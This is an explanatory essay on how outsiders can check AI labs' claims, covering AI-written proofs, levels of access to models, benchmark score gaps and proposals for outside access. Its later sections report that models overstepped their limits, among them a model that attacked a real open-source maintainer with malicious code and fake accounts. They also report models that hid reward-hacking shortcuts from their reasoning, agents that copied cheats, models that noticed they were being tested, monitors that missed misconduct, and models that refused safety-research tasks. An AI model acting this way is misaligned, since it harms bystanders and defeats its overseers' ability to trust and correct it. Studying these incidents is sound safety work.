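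In October OpenAI put hundreds of manuscripts online at once, which mathematicians now call "The Drop". Later that month it posted a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about the least space needed to turn a needle, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem. Everyone could see the work at the same time, but most of the first batch came without a Lean proof, which a computer can check.

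OpenAI took the opposite approach with Yang–Mills. In a statement that Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the company said that its models had written the proof on September 9 and that it had postponed release until the Lean version was complete on October 16. Ten days later it announced the result and gave the material to five physicists, Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On November 3, Douglas and colleagues said they were checking whether the formal definitions matched the standard ones and whether the code matched the written argument. A week later they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean, but not the 1,147-page text, which they "do not claim to fully understand".

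There was soon little reason to withhold the text. Woit reports that within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents and making them public. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had already called for the details to be released immediately. On November 25 the committee released everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it already knew about.

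| | Unit distance, May | October papers | Yang–Mills, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before release | Mathematicians chosen by OpenAI | Lean, for 127 of 372 families of results | Five physicists on a committee convened by OpenAI |
| What outsiders could see when OpenAI announced it | The proof and the checkers' comments | All the manuscripts | The announcement only |
| State in early December | Mathematicians have improved and extended the result | At least three manuscripts withdrawn, and OpenAI takes corrections | All material public, but the physicists have not finished assessing it |

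The committee defended the delay by saying that its review had found a formal theorem that was too weak and earlier work that the proof did not properly credit. Much of the proof rests on techniques that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The committee also noted that preprint servers hold papers for a few days while moderators look at them. A reader of Woit's blog answered that moderators don't publish an extraordinary title and abstract while withholding the paper, which is closer to what happened here. The reader has a point, because although the review was useful, OpenAI had announced the result before the review began, and for a month nobody outside the committee could examine the text. Douglas and colleagues now accept that the group applying a policy of delay shouldn't also set it, and they will release new material as it arrives until physicists have discussed the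 matter openly.

### What checking costs outsiders

Someone still has to check a public proof, even one written in Lean. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by September 20, 12 days after the Navier–Stokes release, that anyone outside OpenAI had compiled the code in a clean setup, checked its axioms and confirmed that the formal statements matched the official problem. Outsiders checked the Riemann proof in one day. They may have been quicker partly because the statement was already in Mathlib and because they had more practice by November.

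Specialists have to read results that lack a Lean proof. First Proof used about 30 referees in June to grade roughly 40 short solutions. In OpenAI's October release, 245 families of results had no Lean proof. Assigning just two referees to each would require 490 reports, on papers that are often longer and harder than First Proof's problems. Referees rarely get paid for this work, which takes time away from their own research.

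The length and style of the papers also make them harder to check. Mathematicians at the Royal Society meeting in October complained that the labs had flooded the field with papers that people can barely follow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, said the labs were doing only one part of the job. The authors may not be able to help either. Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, and he said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

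The labs' announcements also affect which results get attention first. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through its 900-page draft. Alpöge's proof is vastly longer, but it was certified within a day of its announcement because it was in Lean. The Yang–Mills committee has likewise received several submissions from other authors, which it will review as time permits, and it cannot promise to get to every one. It has already spent a month on OpenAI's submission, which it says it neither expected nor asked for.

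It makes sense to check first what a computer can check quickly, but this gives an advantage to whoever can afford to turn a proof into Lean. In John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a mathematician recalls that writing formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Mathlib still lacks much of modern mathematics, and Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues write in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) that formalizing a piece of research can take experts months or years even with AI. The 17 hours for Navier–Stokes suggest that this is changing fast for anyone with a lab's budget. Masullo could in principle do the same with a public model, but the 900 pages to formalize are more than five times the length of OpenAI's paper.

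Barkallah and colleagues propose a cheaper method, in which a public model rewrites an ordinary-language proof as small blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each block separately, which is easier than checking a whole paper at once, and the proof passes only if several independent runs find no error. They tested the method with the small model GPT-5.4 mini on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. It caught considerably more of these errors than the same model did by reading each paper in the usual way. More runs also produce more false alarms, though, and every verdict still depends on a language model's judgment. The rewriting could introduce the kind of mistranslation that Hansen's team found, so the method includes an optional step in which the model compares the blocks with the original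 and repairs any differences.

### The value of a proof that nobody understands yet

One reply to these complaints is that a correct proof is worth having, whoever made it and however they release it. Hundreds of papers and books contain theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Now that the hypothesis has a checked proof, those theorems no longer depend on an assumption, and anyone can use them without understanding Alpöge's 17 million lines or paying Anthropic.

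A Lean proof can also help readers identify papers that are likely to be worth reading. A commenter on Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, who has little patience with AI-written papers, nevertheless argues that if Lean has verified a proof of something new and important, the paper must contain something worthwhile, so it may be worth the trouble of digging for it.

This reply works best for theorems that many other results depend on. It is weaker for the hundreds of smaller results in the October release, where much of the value is in what mathematicians learn from the proof, and weaker still for a counterexample that only exploits a badly worded conjecture. It also does little to help people who lose credit or attention. If Masullo's proof holds up, it may be more useful than before as an explanation, since experts can read it knowing that the conclusion is right, but other mathematicians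 have less reason to hurry.

### Fields without a proof checker

Lean can show that a conclusion follows from equations, but not that the equations describe the world. The Yang–Mills material included a separate construction that OpenAI called a unified completion of the Standard Model, the theory that describes the known particles and most of the forces between them. Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass, and that a theory of this type disagrees with experiment even with one. If he is right, OpenAI's claim is wrong even if the Lean proof is flawless.

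Suppose a company announces that its internal model has designed a protein that sticks to a virus. An outside laboratory can check this without the model if it has the protein's sequence, the ordered list of its building blocks. Software can predict whether the protein will bind to the virus, but the prediction may be wrong, so the laboratory has to make the protein and test it. It would order DNA that codes for the protein, put it into bacteria or other cells to produce the protein, purify the protein, and measure how strongly it binds to the target at different concentrations. This can take weeks and costs money for each design.

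A laboratory result is also less final than a check in Lean. Two laboratories can get different results because they used different cells or conditions. A protein that binds in a test tube may do nothing useful in a patient, and only much longer studies can show whether it does.

Outsiders would find the model's success rate harder to check than any single protein. If the company publishes only the designs that worked, outsiders can't tell whether it tried 20 or 20,000. Even with a complete list, a small test proves little. If a fifth of the designs bind, a laboratory that tests ten at random has about an 11% chance of finding none that do. The company may also keep the sequences secret, to protect a patent or because the protein could be dangerous, leaving outsiders with nothing to test.

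## Checking claims about the models themselves

A checker can verify a published proof from its text alone, but that text isn't enough to verify claims about the model that wrote it, which concern what happened inside the lab or what the model would do next time. For example, no one could have told from OpenAI's First Proof answers in February how much its staff had helped.

A model's 90% score on a test summarizes many runs and depends on which version ran, how many attempts it had and how much compute it used. A claim that a model worked unaided describes a past event, so only records can support it. A claim that a model behaves safely is the broadest, since it covers situations that nobody has tried. How well outsiders can test any of these claims depends on what the lab lets them see.

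### What each kind of access can test

In 2023 Bucknall and Trager divided access into five categories: getting answers from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and knowing how the company made it. Labs have since added filters to their public models and hidden most of the models' raw reasoning, so the table below uses slightly different categories. The access described in each row allows a test that the access in the rows above it does not.

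| What the tester has | A claim the tester can check | Who had it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The released model reaches a certain score | Any customer |
| A version without refusals or filters | The model lacks a dangerous ability | A few trusted testers |
| Raw reasoning | The model held back because it saw the harm | A few trusted testers |
| Weights and internal activity | The model behaves well even when it does not think it is in a test | Normally only the lab, except for open-weight models |
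| Training data and the means to retrain | A particular change in training made the model safer | Normally only the lab, though METR saw some of Anthropic's training records |

A tester can check a model's score just by questioning it, if the questions are fresh and the tester knows which model is answering. Anyone can also test whether a released model can work unaided by giving it one plain prompt and leaving it alone. But if OpenAI sold the model behind its October results, customers who reproduced those results with one prompt still couldn't show that OpenAI had used only one prompt.

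Refusals hide what a model can do, and they also interfere with tests of how it behaves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused safety-related tasks, so nobody knows what those models would have done if they had accepted those tasks.

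A model's raw reasoning helps a tester find out why it acted as it did. Two models may both leave a stranger's computer alone, one because it concluded that an attack would be wrong and the other because it couldn't find a way in, but only the first reason is reassuring. However, this evidence comes from the model under test, which may not write down everything that influences it.

Someone with access to a model's weights can look for things the model doesn't mention. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found internal signs that Mythos 5.1 recognized tests without saying so. A researcher can then suppress those signs and run the task again. If the model behaves worse, its good behavior depended partly on thinking it was being watched.

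None of this explains how the model came to be that way. Bucknall and Trager report that researchers often couldn't explain their own results because they knew too little about a model's design or training. To show that a change in training changed a model's behavior, someone has to compare two models whose training differs only in that respect, which means training at least one of them.

### Scores that belong to a different model

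OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, is the best-known case of a score that customers couldn't reproduce. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested a preview of o3 and reported 75.7% at its usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize found that the public version scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium.

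Both sets of scores were accurate, but they came from different models. OpenAI confirmed that it had tuned the released version for chat and other products, and that it used less compute than the preview. OpenAI had also trained the preview on some of ARC-AGI's public puzzles. The rules allowed this, but it made comparisons with other models harder to interpret.

OpenAI also announced in December that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems of which earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch held some problems back as a check. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the funding.

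Epoch tested the released o3 in April and got about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more compute or a better harness, or that the two tests covered different sets of problems. All of these are plausible, and outsiders couldn't choose between them without OpenAI's records. They found the discrepancy only because OpenAI released a version of o3 four months after announcing it, so nobody outside would have found a similar one in a model that stayed internal.

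Something similar happened in November 2026, when METR tested an early version of the model that Anthropic released as Mythos 5.2. According to Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was better at AI research than the one customers got. Testing a stronger version is the cautious way to judge how dangerous the release might be, but it overstates the model's research ability for someone deciding whether to buy it.

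METR's dispute with Anthropic that autumn was more about wording than measurement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read and in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

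The wording matters beyond publicity because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, read the METR report as showing that Anthropic had probably crossed it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, which Zvi thought could not be reconciled with METR's findings. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

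An ordinary reader can't settle this because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers can't check, for example, METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

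METR's work is also not strictly independent verification, since Anthropic invited METR in and decided what it could publish. But METR used its access to say that Anthropic's public statement had been less informative than it should have been, which a reviewer that only wanted to be invited back would have had little reason to do.

### Cheating, from inside a training run and from outside

During reinforcement learning, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended. Labs penalize shortcuts to discourage them. In October 2026, Google's account of developing its model Gemini 4 Argon described a training run in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

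Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become much more honest, when it had partly learned not to mention its shortcuts. Google cited this result to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

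If Google had released that model, customers would have noticed nothing, because they rarely see raw reasoning. A tester who could see it might have counted it in the model's favor that the reasoning rarely mentioned shortcuts. A more careful tester could have looked for shortcuts in the finished work and found that the reasoning left out more than a third of them, but would have had nothing to compare that share with. Google could identify the cause because it knew what the penalty had been applied to and had figures for the model without it.

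Google chose to publish this. Other labs may have made the same mistake and either missed it or not disclosed it, and outsiders can't tell how often.

Sumer Vaid's November 2026 study also concerned cheating, but it required only the ability to give models tasks and watch what they did. It consisted of 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. The plan was preregistered, or put on record before the experiments began, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

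Vaid found that agents pick up cheating from one another. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Showing them a rejected cheat did little to prevent cheating, and agents that had started cheating kept doing it on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Vaid's experiments directly test a claim about safety. If a lab reports that its model rarely cheats but has tested the model only when it works alone, the result may not hold once customers run the model in teams. Anyone with enough money can repeat the experiments, and Vaid could compare six models, whereas Google described one run of one model.

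A study like this can't show why an agent copies a cheat. Training may have taught the agent to do whatever earns a reward, or the agent may take a teammate's accepted work as a sign of what the user wants. These explanations call for different remedies. To decide between them, a researcher would have to search the training tasks for those that taught the behavior, then train another model without them.

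### One incident, two investigations

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

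In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no sign of real harm. Its security team discovered the activity on July 28, when data began leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against hacking, conditions that ordinary customers did not have.

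UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on October 23. They had shared findings as they worked and agreed that a few researchers at each organization could read the unredacted transcripts.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. The institute's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulator without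 internet access or asked it directly about the maintainer.

When asked about the plan after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked anyway. It did so in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions, and in 3 of 25 when the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack. A tester who had only asked the model about the plan would have wrongly concluded that it would not attack.

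The researchers also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file. Every bad argument favored the conclusion that let the model continue, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as evidence of "motivated reasoning".

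They then placed eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and the main reason found in its raw reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
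| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. It might score worse if attacking were easier, and a tester who couldn't see its raw reasoning wouldn't know that.

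A model with a perfect score may still misbehave occasionally. If it misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 300 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, which would mean 10,000 attacks across a million such tasks. The true limit for Opus 5.5 is higher, because its 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are not independent.

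The Astra figure is also hard to interpret because in 89% of the model's runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet. Another weakness is that the researchers used Claude Opus 5 both to run the simulated exercises and to classify the models' behavior, including Opus 5's own.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs in which Mythos 5 broke the rules. Anthropic also replayed the main run from a point before the attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The two investigations used different methods, and both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models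 behaved much better.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement, but UK AISI can't rule out that those models recognized the test. The institute's data support its caution, since the newer Anthropic models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

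Each investigator had information that the other lacked. UK AISI could compare the raw reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which neither company can normally do because each keeps this text from its competitors. But it had no information about training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

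Anthropic can look for the cause in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of four earlier incidents, describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs that a model had reached the internet. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, and Anthropic reported no further cases as serious as the four it knew about. No outsider could have done that search. But Anthropic's first, smaller scan had missed the fourth incident, and the company found the transcripts containing it while gathering material to share with METR.

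Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems also lets it make claims that nobody else can check. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the company said its internal systems would have flagged the July behavior immediately. That may be true, but Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors, a program that reviews transcripts for misconduct, would probably have missed another Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. An outsider would have to run the July transcripts through Anthropic's monitors to know which case is typical.

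Researchers with access to the weights could resolve the disagreement over the newer models. If they suppressed the internal signs that a model had recognized a test, and it still left strangers alone, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger. The institute would need Anthropic's cooperation to run that experiment, and it already relies on voluntary agreements to receive models, according to The Indian Express.

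### Open-weight models as a substitute

Outsiders who can't access a closed model's internals can do these experiments on an open-weight model. To measure how much difference this makes, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open-weight models. Their study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *The Use of Open Models in Research*, compared the 258 papers that had needed the weights with 137 that used closed models.

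The studies of closed models consisted almost entirely of prompting, giving the model an input and examining the output. Researchers with the weights did seven other kinds of work. Five are impossible without the weights: continuing a model's pretraining on new data, compressing it, combining it with another model, modifying its structure, and measuring how it runs on particular hardware. Companies allow limited versions of the other two, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, but most of the studies that did either needed the weights.

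Academics wrote or co-wrote nearly 90% of the papers that used weights. This is a strong sign that open-weight models let people outside the labs study questions about models that they otherwise couldn't. But the share is high partly because companies do similar work and publish less of it. The sample is also not random, because for the most popular model families the researchers reviewed only the 100 most cited papers.

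Most of the models in these papers had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one or a few graphics chips. Their size is why researchers with little money use them, and also the main reason to doubt that the findings apply to the strongest systems. CSET's study counts what people did with open-weight models but does not test whether their results also held for closed ones.

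UK AISI's results are a reason to take this doubt seriously. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code about 200 times as often as its immediate successor, Mythos 5.1. If consecutive versions of one model can differ that much, a model with 7 billion parameters is a poor guide to either. The institute also found that attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, so a small model that never attacked anyone might have been too weak to try.

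Open weights don't show how a model was trained, either. Miller and colleagues note that the developers of many open-weight models do not publish the training code or document the data. Outsiders can train such a model further and see what changes, but they can't repeat its original training with something left out. The few developers that release everything, such as the Allen Institute for AI, make that possible in principle for anyone who can pay for a new training run.

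Some kinds of finding should transfer between models better than others. An outside team could deliberately repeat Google's accident by penalizing a small open-weight model for the shortcuts it admits to in its reasoning. If the model stopped admitting to them but kept taking them, that would show that such a penalty can teach concealment, and other developers would have reason to look for the same effect in their own models. If the model didn't learn to hide anything, the result would provide very little evidence about Gemini.

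## Proposals for giving outsiders access

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but the companies that own the strongest models decide what outsiders can do with them. In 2026 mathematicians, AI researchers and governments made several proposals to change that, some of which conflict. One would keep internal models away from open problems until the public has the same models, while another would let more people use internal models on those problems now.

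### A request to stop

On September 29 the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine scholars working through the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked AI labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that other scientists can't use. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with this request. According to The Indian Express, the group fears a two-tier system in which the labs get ahead of everyone else and mathematicians lose their place in their own subject.

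If labs stopped using unreleased models on hard problems, it would mostly help people who are already working on those problems. If OpenAI had waited until customers could buy its new model before using it on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge would have had at least three more months to finish their project. The labs would lose their head start in mathematics but still have more compute. On the day a lab released a model, it could run 10,000 agents on a problem where a university could afford only ten.

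The request also has drawbacks. Without the September results, mathematicians would have had less warning of what was coming. Read strictly, the request would rule out some of the best tests of the capability gap, such as Adamczewski and Bloom's test of a pre-release Astra. First Proof can't replace those tests while it admits only public models. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a lab was complying, since it could solve a problem in private and announce the proof the day after releasing the model.

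AGMAI's independence is important because OpenAI prompted its creation. AGMAI explains that OpenAI approached some of the group's members about an external advisory board, and that they instead formed an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited the others. Members accept no payment, publish their recommendations, and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public.

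El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* reports that the group of mathematicians OpenAI brought together may give the company advice it hasn't asked for. The pace of OpenAI's internal work is outside the group's remit, so the members' request to stop is some evidence that they meant what they said about independence.

Hairer concedes that labs can ignore the group and will try to spin whatever it says. He joined because he thinks mathematicians who refuse to tell a company how to do better when it asks can hardly complain about its behavior afterwards. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared, and that mathematicians would do better to organize themselves. Buzzi has a point about the companies' motives, but advisers on a company's payroll would have found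 it much harder to publicly tell it to stop.

### Rules for labs that carry on

AGMAI wrote most of its document on the assumption that the labs will not stop. The group asked mathematicians what responsible release would mean and received over 600 replies. It reports that a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations. A plurality may be less than half, and the people who answered were not a random sample. The survey concerned one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without giving details. It is therefore better evidence for the rules for release than for the request to stop.

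If a mathematician fully understands a paper, AGMAI proposes the usual process of a preprint, peer review and talks. For results that nobody understands yet, it proposes that the lab do much of the work that mathematicians would otherwise have to do afterwards.

OpenAI released its October results a week later and said it had drawn on this advice. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes what the company added to the manuscripts, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes what it left out. The table compares the main recommendations with OpenAI's response.

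| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Plans to keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics |
| Search the literature and cite the source of each idea | Set up a procedure for citations and promised better ones in future |
| Write each proof up like an ordinary paper | Promised better exposition in future |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, while exploring community-hosted ones |
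| Publish the model's name, prompts, summarized reasoning, running time and cost | Published ten reasoning summaries and compute estimates, but no name or prompts |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Had Lean proofs for about a third of the result families at release |
| Explain the choice of problems and count the comparable failures | Gave the number attempted, about 4,000, but no list of failures |
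| Fund the work of understanding the results | Gave $5 million to a fund nine days later |

The first row comes from The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI has continued to work on some of the others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results later had a formal version, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

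OpenAI mostly adopted the recommendations that were easy to follow. The prompts it did not publish matter most for judging its advantage, because they would help outsiders check whether staff had supplied any of the mathematics. Even if labs followed every recommendation, they would still work just as fast. The recommendations help outsiders check, understand or extend a result that a lab has already reached.

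Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the group told the public its involvement did not validate the results and that publication was only a first step. That did not satisfy the Association for Human Mathematics, a US-based organization with a reported 752 members, who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. The Indian Express quotes its complaint that OpenAI had overlooked the group's central request and that posting over 700 files at once demonstrated power rather than scholarship. The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

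### Proposals that need no help from the labs

More access would not answer every objection. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a letter from 25 Fields medalists posted by Tao (2026), does not request it. The medalists argue that famous problems are valuable because solving one used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which people then discussed, simplified and eventually put in textbooks. They also often give students problems chosen to develop their skills. If companies mass-produce answers, mathematics may lose both benefits. Giving every department an internal model could make this worse by producing answers even faster.

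Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by September 22. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argued that symbolic calculation, and later computer-assisted proofs, had already changed ideas of what counts as understanding. No individual can fully understand the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages, yet mathematicians accept it. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. But mathematicians learned as they built that classification over decades, while with an AI proof they would have to start from the finished text.

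The medalists left the remedies to others, but the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) makes specific proposals. Sixteen people drafted it over eight months after a conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration says that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. It calls on governments to fund public computing at university, national and international levels, and on mathematical organizations to support research laboratories that are administratively and financially independent of industry.

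Public computing would help researchers who can't pay for large runs and those who refuse to depend on AI companies. It would reduce the labs' advantage in compute and let people keep unpublished ideas on machines that no competitor owns. New York already has part of this in Empire AI, a shared computing project launched in 2024 for the state's public and private research institutions. The Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) offers $6 million for two-year research programs there, in addition to the $75 million the foundation gave so that its own researchers and the City University of New York could take part.

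A public cluster can't run a model whose weights are private, so its users would have to rely on weaker, open-weight models. The Leiden drafters accept this limitation and ask mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". That is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to understand a subject, but a harder one for someone competing to get a result first, or for a student who needs results to get a job.

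Universities could make it matter less who proves a result first. In October, 32 mathematicians from academia, government and industry met at Harvard. Their report, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026), recommends that the field stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, particularly where AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It also recommends that departments give credit for explaining a proof, asking a good question or maintaining a formal library, and that they value independent proofs and partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them.

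Under such rules, a young mathematician who was close to proving a theorem would lose less if a lab proved it first. Departments can adopt the rules without asking any company, but candidates will benefit only once most of the people who hire and fund them agree. The rules would not help with research on AI itself, where a lab's gain doesn't depend on credit.

### Sharing the models

On October 15 OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million to a program to be run by the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* puts the total at $15 million. The foundation, not the companies, will choose who gets the money, partly through an open call. The money will pay for workshops, conferences and lectures. The companies will also give access to models and compute to researchers the foundation supports,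 including those in other basic sciences.

This support helps with the cost of using AI and of understanding its results. Whether it narrows the capability gap depends on which models the companies provide. Anthropic promises "Claude access" and OpenAI promises "access to our models", but neither announcement mentions unreleased models. The sums are small compared with the labs' own spending. At customer prices, OpenAI's $5 million would not pay for a search like the one it ran for Navier–Stokes.

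Ana Caraiani objected at the Royal Society that institutions in most countries, including Romania, can't apply to the program. Security is unlikely to be the reason if the program offers public models, because both companies already sell those in Romania. A program like this can narrow the gap between lab staff and American or British mathematicians while widening the gap between those mathematicians and mathematicians elsewhere.

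Peter Woit reports hearing that a workshop at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California led some US theorists to form a private group, which is seeking preferred access to models and compute from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group is reportedly open only to Americans for now, with a committee considering which foreigners to admit and a long-term plan to open it to many more people. Woit is a critic of the physicists involved and his account is secondhand, so the details may be wrong.

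If the account is right, those theorists would gain much of what lab staff have, and their competitors would have to compete with another group of insiders. The workshop also held sessions for academics only. Woit was told that many participants feared people connected to the labs would take their ideas and use better models to finish the work first.

Safety researchers have a different claim to access, because their work is meant to keep the labs' own models from doing harm. Nardo proposes giving them the same models as lab staff, which would close more of the capability gap than the Simons program does, but for far fewer people. The objection is that these researchers often need models without safeguards, which labs guard most closely. They would also depend on the companies they are supposed to criticize. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic suggests that this doesn't always silence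 critics, though METR is unusually well known and harder for a lab to cut off than a lone academic.

### Putting outsiders inside

Other proposals would send outsiders into the labs to inspect models but not let them use the models for their own research. In his November essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei outlined legislation that would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. It would also let the government block risky training.

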